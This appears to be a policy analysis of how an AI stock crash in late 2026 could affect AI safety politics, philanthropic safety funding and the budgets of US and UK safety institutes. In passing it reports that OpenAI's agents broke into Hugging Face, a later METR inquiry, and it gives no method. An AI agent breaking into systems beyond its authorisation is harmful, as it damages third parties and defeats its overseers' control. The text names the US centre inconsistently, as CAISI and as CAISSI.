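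This is much the same coalition that Remmelt hopes to see. Both writers expect a crash to discredit talk of very powerful AI and to strengthen people who dislike AI companies for other reasons. Remmelt thinks those people could restrain the companies when safety researchers no longer can. Leicht fears that they would replace careful policy with crude policy, which might miss the most serious risks, such as those from AI that companies use internally and never sell.

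Remmelt therefore wants to organise now, outside the AI safety movement, while Leicht tells advocates who relied on bold forecasts to keep quiet after a crash and return when interest revives, because every appearance would remind people of what they used to say. Keeping quiet may protect their reputations, but it is risky if Ramzanali is right about Dodd-Frank, because a Congress in a hurry would use whatever proposals were ready, and other people would write the law while safety specialists stayed quiet.

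### What Americans wanted before the sell-off

The politics had already changed from what Leicht described by the time shares began to fall. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among Republicans, 61% wanted more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also reports a survey in which distrust of big technology companies crossed party lines.

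Ramzanali's proposal for a new agency might be popular too. In a Harvard and Harris survey covered in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry, a preference that would suit an independent testing organisation better than a ministry.

These figures don't show why people want regulation. A voter who is angry about electricity bills and a voter who is afraid of losing control of AI both count towards the 66%. An Associated Press and NORC poll comes closer to showing their reasons. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government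 to protect workers, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. A Reuters/Ipsos poll summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) is consistent with these results.

The security incidents of 2026 probably explain some of this. When Remmelt and Leicht wrote, the case for strict rules relied heavily on forecasts, and a crash can make forecasters less credible. But OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, and a crash would not change that. A safety institute can now ask for money to prevent a repeat, which is easier to defend in a budget hearing than a request based on a prediction about 2030.

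Still, the incidents could make people distrust the companies without convincing them that AI itself is a threat. A sceptic can blame the break-in on ordinary carelessness by a firm cutting corners.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm among members of Congress in September after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat wanted to "act with urgency", which does not fit Leicht's account of a left that dismisses such warnings as salesmanship.

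But the older suspicion persisted. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were burning through money. This argument combines distrust of the companies with doubt about the danger. It would become more persuasive in a stall, when any company that paused a model for safety reasons would also be saving cash.

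### How politicians explained the falling market

The political argument over a crash began before the worst of the selling. In late October, Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and eleven colleagues introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies or shielding their executives. They also want emergency help for workers and pensioners, and new transparency rules to prevent future bubbles. Casar said AI companies that fail "should go bankrupt" (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026).

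The resolution's supporters include a teachers' union, consumer finance groups, an interfaith investor group and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. They form a small version of the alliance Remmelt thought the safety movement was too insular to join. However, the resolution's demands are almost entirely about money, and it is non-binding, as Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*.

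Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. The market rallied the next day and plunged the day after that. Berkowitz (2026), in *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*, attributes the plunge to investors' worries about new members who had campaigned on restricting AI. President Trump told voters, "you only have yourselves to blame!" On 22 November he wrote that the market had lost more than $6 trillion since the election and blamed this "100%" on Democrats and their "Anti Growth" policies, according to Raw Story's *'It will only get worse'* (2026).

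The 100% figure is plainly wrong, because tighter credit and the Nvidia scandal also drove the selling. The new majorities do not take their seats until January, but expected regulation can move share prices before anyone votes on it, so the charge has some merit. Newsweek's *Poll of the day* (2026) said even Trump's critics would struggle to argue with his logic, and asked readers whether controlling the technology should come before economic growth.

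Remmelt and Leicht mostly pictured the crash coming first and its political effects following. Leicht recognized that investors depend on political support and might panic if it weakened, but neither writer addressed the possibility that voters would blame regulation for the crash. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and the companies are untrustworthy, and still oppose a new law because their pension has shrunk. In the Associated Press poll, most adults also rated economic growth as highly important.

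In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Krugman (2026) blames the companies' business model. He calls AI a remarkable technology but doubts that today's leading developers will keep the profits from it, since Chinese open-weight models offer most of the performance at a much lower price. He writes that these developers may turn out to be "future WorldComs", after the telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002. On this view, we would learn very little from a crash about whether AI is dangerous. Cheap rivals would increase the amount of testing needed.

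In these early reactions, Trump blamed Democrats, Democrats blamed billionaires and Krugman blamed competition. None of them argued that AI had turned out to be harmless. This is only weak evidence against the fear that warnings about AI would lose all credibility, because prices have been falling for just a few weeks and AI itself has kept improving. A two-year stall, or one in which AI progress also stopped, would test the credibility of those warnings much more severely.

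Few polls were taken during the sell-off itself. In early November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Associated Press poll had found 67% disapproval in October, but it covered all adults, so the lower November figure is not evidence that opinion softened as shares fell. Trump has backed voluntary safeguards and can still veto bills from the new Congress. He also controls the Justice Department, so even the prosecutions in Ramzanali's programme depend on his administration.

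### What would favour each view

Repeating Navigator's question this winter would be a useful first test. If the 66% fell sharply while AI kept improving, Leicht's fear would look justified. If it held or rose while share prices kept falling, Remmelt's view would look stronger. The Associated Press question about human control might be more revealing, since people can want to punish AI companies without believing that their models are dangerous.

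Congress will provide stronger evidence. Leicht's argument gains support if members start quoting old forecasts back at safety researchers in hearings, or cite the crash as a reason to cut the testing centre. Remmelt's gains support if companies that used to defeat bills start failing to block them, particularly bills on liability or limits on computing power. A law passed during a slump that made AI companies open unreleased models to outside testers would go further than even Remmelt expects.

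At present a mixed result looks more likely, with new rules on debt, bailouts and competition but nothing extra for testing. Remmelt would then have been right that a crash creates an opening, and Leicht would have been right that safety policy would gain little from it. Trump's explanation could still prevail over both of theirs. The sign would be if Democrats who won their seats by promising to restrict AI went quiet on the subject after their constituents' retirement accounts shrank.

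## How much private safety funding depends on AI share prices

Most safety researchers outside government and AI companies depend on grants from a few very rich people, who hold much of their wealth in technology shares or cryptocurrency. When a donor's shares fall, their foundation sets a smaller budget for the next year, and research groups that apply to renew their grants get less or nothing. Grants often run for one to three years, so researchers may lose their jobs long after the crash, perhaps when share prices have recovered.

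### The largest donor

Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, chooses where most of this money goes. It mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). AI safety accounts for a modest part of that. Coefficient's grants for technical safety research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025.

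According to an estimate from early 2025, Good Ventures supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. If Good Ventures halved its grant to one of them, the organisation would lose 40% of its income. Its other donors, who gave the remaining 20%, would have to triple their gifts to fill the gap.

Moskovitz made his money at Facebook, now Meta, one of the five companies behind the $3 trillion of spending commitments. In 2024 Good Ventures still appeared to hold Meta shares. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that they moved that stake to a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit's wealth depends on Anthropic's share price as long as it keeps the stake.

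Relying on a few large donors is risky even when markets are calm. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding many right-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could have feelings, and groups linked to the "rationalist" community around the forum LessWrong. Some of those groups had no other large donor.

The smaller donors mostly hold similar assets. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gives tens of millions of dollars a year, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency wealth pays for the Navigation Fund, whose grants to all causes grew from $4 million in its first year to over $60 million by 2025. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $665 million. Cryptocurrencies have usually fallen along with technology shares, so these donors would probably be short of money at the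 same time as Good Ventures.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, could make all of these sums look small. The company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Together with a private placement, the sale raised $119.5 billion for Anthropic and the co-founders who sold shares, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

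Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. These pledges are worth $112 billion at the sale price, 800 times what Coefficient granted for technical safety in 2025. In February, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $38 billion. Their value has nearly tripled since then, although the founders have not pledged a larger share.

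Anthropic's shares have swung widely since they began trading on 19 November. They closed that day at $97.17 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November*). On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the IPO price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By 3 December they were at about $120 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*). The founders' pledges were worth $102 billion at the 24 November low and about $161 billion on 3 December.

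Some of the rebound may have had little to do with AI. The index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its main indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The shares rose 15.86% that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*).

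Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described Anthropic's listing as a widely watched proxy for AI shares. It has been a poor proxy so far, since Anthropic's shares have climbed while Nvidia's and Oracle's have fallen. That helps people seeking grants from Anthropic's founders this winter, but it also means that the new money depends heavily on one company, which could lose to a competitor even in a good year for the rest of the industry.

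Anthropic's employees, with the company's matching gifts, may give away nearly as much as its founders. When an employee donates shares, the company adds some of its own, and about half of the staff take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic expects roughly 20% of its shares, worth $300 billion at the sale price, to go to the public good through the founders' pledges, the staff scheme and a new company fund. Subtracting the founders' $112 billion and the fund's $75 billion leaves roughly $110 billion for the staff gifts and the company's match.

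The company matches gifts with a special class of its own stock, not cash. It could therefore keep matching gifts in a slump, when cash might be scarce, but the gifts and the match would lose value together.

The lock-up prevents many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne. Before then, an approaching expiry will free 165 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at early December prices, according to Moadel. If insiders sell heavily when they are first allowed to, the price could drop just as their colleagues begin to donate.

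Two of Anthropic's founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering, according to Dina. But the pledges imply that the average founder held about $20 billion of shares at the sale price, so these sales left nearly all of their wealth in Anthropic.

### Which pledges are binding

The founders' pledges are not legally binding, so the founders can delay their gifts, change their minds or give the money to other causes, such as fighting malaria. But fear of losing control of the company probably won't stop them from giving. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before the sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special "Class F" share, so they should be able to part with ordinary shares and stay in charge.

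Gifts that employees have already made are more secure. Many go through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Once the shares are in the account, the donor cannot take them back. But US law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so a gift could take ten years to reach a researcher.

Anthropic's own fund is a weaker commitment than its size suggests. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company and not an independent charity. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline. The fund's support is therefore pro-cyclical, since it can receive extra shares when each share is worth more but not in a slump.

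The fund may not pay for much safety research anyway. Anthropic says it does that research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value, and its example of a use for the fund is helping workers displaced by AI. The fund's shares also can't pay for lobbying or political donations, so campaigners for stricter AI laws will probably get little from it.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26% of the company. Investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion in spring 2026, which made the stake worth about $220 billion. Charity law already binds those shares to the foundation's mission, so the foundation does not depend on a founder keeping a promise. It is much less certain how much will go to safety. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for protecting society from harm by AI, but it did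 not set a timetable or say how it would divide the money. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its programmes, including health, jobs and community projects. Its first large round of grants, $40.5 million in late 2025, went to community nonprofits.

Only the donor with by far the smallest fortune of the three has a long record of paying safety researchers. Coefficient has no legal duty to continue either, but US law requires a private foundation like Good Ventures to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, though not necessarily on AI safety.

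### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has relied on a sudden new fortune before. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised to give away almost all his wealth. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million and perhaps as much as $1 billion that year on AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term risks.

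The fund moved fast, giving outside advisers their own budgets to hand out and committing about $160 million by September. It may have roughly doubled the money available for AI safety. People left secure jobs to start new organisations, which was reasonable if the money was going to last.

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay them because about $8 billion of their money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund, which had paid out less than it had committed, would probably fail to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

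Grantees who were still waiting for their money got nothing more, and some had already hired people. Those who had been paid risked having to give money back, because bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company claw back some of the payments it made before it collapsed, and the fund's gifts had come at least partly from customers' deposits.

The Alignment Research Center, the safety group whose testing team later became METR, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism charities, agreed to give back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In October 2023, almost a year after FTX collapsed, the administrators were still seeking information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, and a charity in that position could not safely spend the money it still held.

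Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply for help, but it paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it decided how much to raise its standards. The field had roughly as much funding as before FTX, with many more people competing for it, and projects that would have won a grant in 2021 no longer did.

Two to three years is a fair estimate of how long the field as a whole took to recover, though any organisation that closed in 2023 did not. Coefficient's technical safety grants were still only $40 million in 2024 and more than tripled the following year.

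The most important difference between Anthropic and FTX is that FTX's gifts came out of a fraud. Anthropic has real customers, and if its shares halved, nobody would have grounds to demand money back from a charity that had already sold the shares it received. But a safety group that hires based on a pledge can run out of money even if the donor is honest.

### What would remain after a fall of 50% or 90%

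Good companies' shares have fallen this far before. Nvidia lost more than half of its value in 2018 and again in 2022, and nearly half this autumn. Amazon lost more than 90% after the dot-com boom and survived. Anthropic is particularly exposed to a stall because it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and had $131 billion on hand before the share sale.

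To compare the pledges with present grants, we assume that donors give away 5% of the pledged wealth each year, about the legal minimum for a private foundation, and that a tenth of their giving goes to AI safety. The second figure is a guess. Anthropic's donors care about AI safety more than most rich people do, but global health and animal welfare charities are courting them too. The table leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, for the reasons above, and the OpenAI Foundation.

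| Anthropic's share price | Founders' pledges | Staff gifts and company match | All grants per year | AI safety grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (the sale price) | $112 billion | $110 billion | $11 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 50% lower | $56 billion | $55 billion | $5.6 billion | $560 million |
| 90% lower | $11 billion | $11 billion | $1.1 billion | $110 million |

Coefficient gave $140 million for technical safety in 2025. This understates total safety funding because it leaves out policy work and every other donor. Even if the true total is two or three times as large, the pledges would exceed it after a 50% fall in share prices. After a 90% fall, they would provide slightly less than Coefficient's grants alone.

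Coefficient would probably have less money too. If it halved its technical safety grants to $70 million in the same crash, the two sources together would still give researchers about $180 million a year, more than Coefficient gave in 2025. On these assumptions, safety research would have more money after a catastrophic fall in AI shares than it had before Anthropic's donors arrived.

The result depends heavily on the guess that a tenth of donors' giving goes to AI safety. If the share were only 2%, the pledges would bring in about $220 million a year at the sale price and $22 million after a 90% fall. Donors' choice of causes therefore matters about as much as a serious crash. Founders who believed that the next few years were decisive could also make up for a 75% fall in the shares by giving away 20% of their wealth a year instead of 5%.

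A 90% fall would also cut the OpenAI Foundation's stake to about $22 billion, less than the $25 billion it has committed. Even selling all its shares in the company it controls would not cover the commitment.

### Hiring before the money arrives

If safety organisations grew until they spent everything the pledges could provide at the sale price, plus Coefficient's grants, they would be spending about $1.2 billion a year. The same crash that left $180 million would then force them to cut spending by about 85%. If they had stayed at their 2025 size, $180 million would have been an increase in their funding.

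The stronger reason to worry about AI share prices is that safety organizations could hire more people than they could pay after a crash. The pledges are so large that a crash could hardly leave the field with less money than it had in 2025, but it could easily leave far too little to cover the payroll. Researchers would lose jobs they had taken because of funding that existed only as the value of shares, which is roughly what happened in 2022.

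Charities already have reasons to be optimistic. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, and AsiaOne describes nonprofits preparing to expand. But it quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund company, expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did. He may be right, though his company benefits when people open accounts.

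Even without a crash, a delay in donations could leave safety groups short of money. Suppose a group that spends $2 million a year and has $1 million in reserve raises its annual spending to $5 million in January because it expects gifts from Anthropic staff in the spring. It now needs an extra $250,000 a month, so its reserve will last until the end of April. If the donors wait for a better share price, or put their shares in a donor-advised fund while they decide what to support, the group will be laying people off in May even though no one has withdrawn a pledge.

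Giving away money also requires people to assess grants. In late 2025, Coefficient had three people investigating technical safety grants, or about $47 million of grants each. Giving away $1.1 billion a year at that rate would take 24 people. Estimates of how many people worldwide do this work seriously, across all donors, range from 30 to 60. Coefficient's grants grew almost in step with its staff, and it believes their average quality held up, which suggests that it had been missing good projects for lack of people to assess them.

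If nobody prepares before the cash arrives, good projects will go unfunded in 2027 while billions of dollars sit in charitable accounts. Training a couple of dozen grantmakers early would be a small risk, since it would cost a few million dollars a year and they would be useful even if the pledges shrank. Signing a ten-year lease on a laboratory is much riskier.

### Mission hedging

Some safety donors hold AI shares on purpose as a form of mission hedging, which means holding assets that rise in value when the problem the donor cares about gets worse. If AI advances faster than expected, it becomes more dangerous and safety work becomes more urgent, but the shares should also be worth more. If AI disappoints, the donor has less money, but there is also less danger to address.

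In a simple example of how this is supposed to work, a donor has $100 million and sees two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances quickly and each dollar spent on safety does two units of good. In the other, AI advances slowly and each dollar does one unit. If the donor invested the $100 million in ordinary shares, it would grow to $150 million in either future. In AI shares, it would grow to $250 million in the fast future and shrink to $50 million in the slow one.

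Both portfolios are worth $150 million on average, but the ordinary shares produce an average of 225 million units of good (half of 2 × 150 plus half of 150), while the AI shares produce 275 million (half of 2 × 250 plus half of 50). The AI shares produce more good because they are worth more when money is most useful.

The hedge works in a technical stall, when AI stops improving and its shares fall along with the danger. It fails in a funding stall, when AI keeps improving and a dollar still does two units of good, but the AI shares are worth only $50 million. If *q* is the chance of a funding stall in a fast future, the AI shares do 275 − 200*q* million units of good on average. They do less good than ordinary shares when *q* is greater than a quarter.

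The numbers are invented, and in practice ordinary shares would also fall in an AI crash, so the hedge would look less bad next to them. Still, a donor who hedges is betting that rapid progress will usually make AI shareholders rich, and this autumn most AI shares fell while models kept improving.

Defenders of holding AI shares reply that selling them is also a bet. If AI transforms the economy, AI companies might grow from a small part of the stock market to half of it or more, and a donor who had sold all their AI shares would miss most of that growth just when safety money was most needed. Critics compare safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil companies, and fear that the shares will bias the donors' judgement about whether to slow AI down. A few pessimists would rather hold assets that gain when AI shares crash, because they think a crash would slow AI development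 and they want money to spend during the slowdown.

Shares in a single company are a weaker hedge than shares in the whole industry. If Krugman is right that cheap Chinese models will take the profits, AI could become much more dangerous while Anthropic's shares sink. A lock-up also weakens the hedge, because an employee who cannot sell until spring cannot use the shares to pay for urgent work in January, whatever they are worth.

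Cryptocurrency may add to the risk for safety funding rather than hedge against it. In early December Bitcoin fell more than 13% in 24 hours as people asked whether AI could break its security, according to headlines carried with *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (每日经济新闻, 2026). The article itself reports a record close for Anthropic in the same week. EconoTimes reports that US agencies said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. But if an AI system ever did break that cryptography, donors like McCaleb could lose much of their fortunes because AI had become more dangerous.

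FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic and held almost 8% of the company, a stake that would have been a very good hedge. FTX's administrators sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers. Even allowing for the shares Anthropic has issued since, it would now be worth tens of billions of dollars.

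## How secure the budgets of government safety institutes are

A crash would take longer to reach government safety institutes than charities, because officials draft public budgets long before anyone spends the money. US departments normally send their proposals to the White House budget office in September, more than a year before the fiscal year begins. The Commerce Department had therefore probably finished its proposal for 2028 before AI shares began to fall in October 2026. The first request drafted entirely during a slump would be for 2029.

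### How a slump would reach a public budget

The boom brings in tax on share gains, technology salaries and company profits, and a slump would reduce that revenue. US federal revenue from capital gains tax fell by more than half in the two years after the dot-com boom. This time, the tax break for new equipment would offset some of the loss, because a profitable company that stopped buying servers would have fewer deductions and owe more tax.

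In a budget shortfall, a government safety institute is more likely to be hurt by a general order to cut spending by 5% or 10% than by closure. A department can most easily meet such an order by leaving posts empty in its newest offices, such as the safety institute. Even a large shortfall would not force a government to close the institute, since closing it would save almost nothing.

Funding also depends on political attention. On 12 November 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. A nationwide ground stop followed the next day, and by 17 November the request had grown to $50.1 billion, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The increase was about 700 times what the president had requested for CAISSI for 2027. If the AI boom stalled, legislators would worry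 about failing lenders and shrunken pensions, though a serious AI accident could quickly return their attention to AI safety.

In Washington, much of the argument for funding CAISI is about beating China. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) justify a larger budget partly by America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations urged House appropriators to fund NIST's AI work to keep the country's "edge" (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the research group FAR.AI, which presumably care about more than the American lead but chose an argument that might persuade a Republican House. That argument would be weaker in a technical stall, when there would be less of a lead to defend, but might be stronger in a funding stall,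 especially if China kept investing while American companies cut back.

Finally, a stall could hurt safety institutes even if their budgets were not cut, because an AI company short of cash or staff can stop giving them free computing and early access to its models.

### CAISSI's $10 million

Congress gave the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress counted about $15 million because it included part of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government computing. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the centre has probably lost a third of its income since fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, although no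 one voted to cut it.

The 2026 budget agreement also gives CAISI little protection. Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million of it on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. Because the $10 million is a maximum, a Commerce secretary who lost interest in the centre could spend less on it and still comply.

The president requested far more for 2027: $27 million according to the Institute for Progress, or $28 million according to Gates and Szakal, who work on NIST's budget and planning. The higher figure probably includes an adjustment for inflation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16.1 million and 34 posts to the agency's AI programme, plus $0.9 million for rising costs. Adding both amounts to the centre's $11 million base gives $28 million, or about $27 million without the allowance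 for rising costs.

This was the only programme increase in the whole NIST request. Excluding one-off projects chosen by members of Congress, the president proposed cutting the agency's budget by 28%, including its work on quantum technology, biotechnology and cybersecurity. At least in spring 2026, the White House was willing to protect AI testing while cutting NIST's other scientific work. But the increase would leave CAISI more dependent on one administration's enthusiasm for AI, and on an agency with less money to share if that enthusiasm faded.

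The House committee's bill for 2027 would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, 14% less than in 2026 and slightly less than the president requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut at $119 million. CAISI is funded from the same account, so a big increase for the centre would mean deeper cuts elsewhere in the laboratories. The Senate's bills, by contrast, would keep most civilian research funding close to its 2026 level, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as a way to make America more competitive, again relying on the argument about the AI race.

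A vote in Congress doesn't guarantee that the money gets spent. Members have complained that agencies are delaying or redirecting research funds, and the Senate's drafts include new reporting rules in response. An agency could easily delay or redirect funds meant for a small centre whose budget has a maximum but no minimum.

### How the Institute for Progress arrived at $84 million

The Institute for Progress estimated how many people the centre would need for each task assigned by the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 or by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It assumed each person would cost about $350,000 a year. That is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST.

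| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |

These come to $52 million. The think tank then added the cost of managers and support staff and 10% for other overheads, followed by a further 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The $84 million total implies that about $65 million would go on employing people, enough for roughly 185 staff.

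It also estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million, close to the president's request. The smaller centre could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or to help set up a proposed network through which banks and utilities would warn one another about AI attacks.

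The staff estimate is reasonably well grounded, since the researchers interviewed people at leading testing organisations and compared their numbers with UK AISI's. They admit that their single pay rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior scientists. The computing estimate looks weaker after METR's costly inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The plan also relies on agreements with companies to test unreleased models. If those agreements lapsed in a stall, the $84 million centre could test only models already on sale or free to download.

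Congress does not have to supply all the money. Commerce Department leaders could move some from NIST's main research account, about 70% of which is flexible, or from a fund for one-off expenses that usually provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay the centre to test models for them. These routes are quick because they need no new vote, but that also means a later secretary could quickly end the support.

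### The bill to put the centre into law

No law requires the centre to exist. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-sponsor of the EPIC Act, wrote a bill to change that, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

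An authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, but the appropriators decide each year how much to provide. The bill would therefore protect the centre's existence better than its budget. A future government would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law before it could abolish the centre, but it could still use the yearly votes to shrink the centre to a handful of people.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a larger bill that would give the centre a legal basis and pre-empt many state AI laws. AI companies would generally rather follow one federal law than fifty state ones, so their lobbyists have a reason to support the bill. A stall could weaken those lobbyists and leave the centre with less political support. If the bill passed, it might secure CAISSI but eliminate state offices such as New York's, and overall safety capacity could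 shrink.

Like the EPIC Act, Obernolte's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. If it lapses, he would have to reintroduce it in a House controlled by Democrats. Lofgren's support suggests the idea would survive, but the new majority might want stricter duties for the centre, and President Trump could veto a bill that included them.

### Temporary funding after 11 December

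The government has been running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate of spending. American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report* predicted this in August, when the Senate had not yet begun formal work on its bills. The resolution expires on 11 December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, most federal work that does not protect life or property has to stop, probably including most model testing.

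A longer freeze is more likely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft by the Republican appropriations chairman Tom Cole, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. It includes full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department.

By 19 March, nearly half the fiscal year will have passed. At a rate of $10 million a year, CAISSI would have received about $4.7 million by then, compared with $13 million under the president's request. If Congress then approved the full $28 million, the centre would have just over six months to recruit and train 34 people. Managers can't responsibly offer permanent jobs before then, because the money may never come.

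The delay also means that a new Congress would set the centre's 2027 budget, several months into the sell-off. This is the most direct way the falling market could affect the centre in the near future. The president made his request during the boom, but the final vote may come after retirement accounts have been shrinking all winter.

### White House control

CAISSI has been losing independence as well. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It also lacks a permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre.

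Critics fear that the White House could suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. That may be true while Trump is interested in AI, but his interest could fade if AI shares kept falling.

The silence could also hurt the centre at budget time. A body that publishes useful reports gains defenders among the journalists, companies and state officials who use them, but the centre's secret work is known mainly to the administration. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support, but it is an awkward advocate because the centre tests it, particularly if it is losing money. Congress closed another small technical body with few powerful supporters in 1995, when it defunded its own Office of Technology Assessment.

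### UK AISI's larger budget and missing law

ABC News reports that UK AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. The institute's own figure is slightly higher, at £66 million. The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, unless the think tank counted British spending that the other figures leave out. The US federal government spends about four times as much as the British government, so matching an $80 million budget would take a little over $300 million.

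The British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026. If the money has to last four years, it would add £30 million a year, nearly half of the £66 million budget. If the institute spent it quickly on hiring, it could not keep the new staff. The announcement came in the first month of the sell-off, so falling AI shares had not yet put ministers off.

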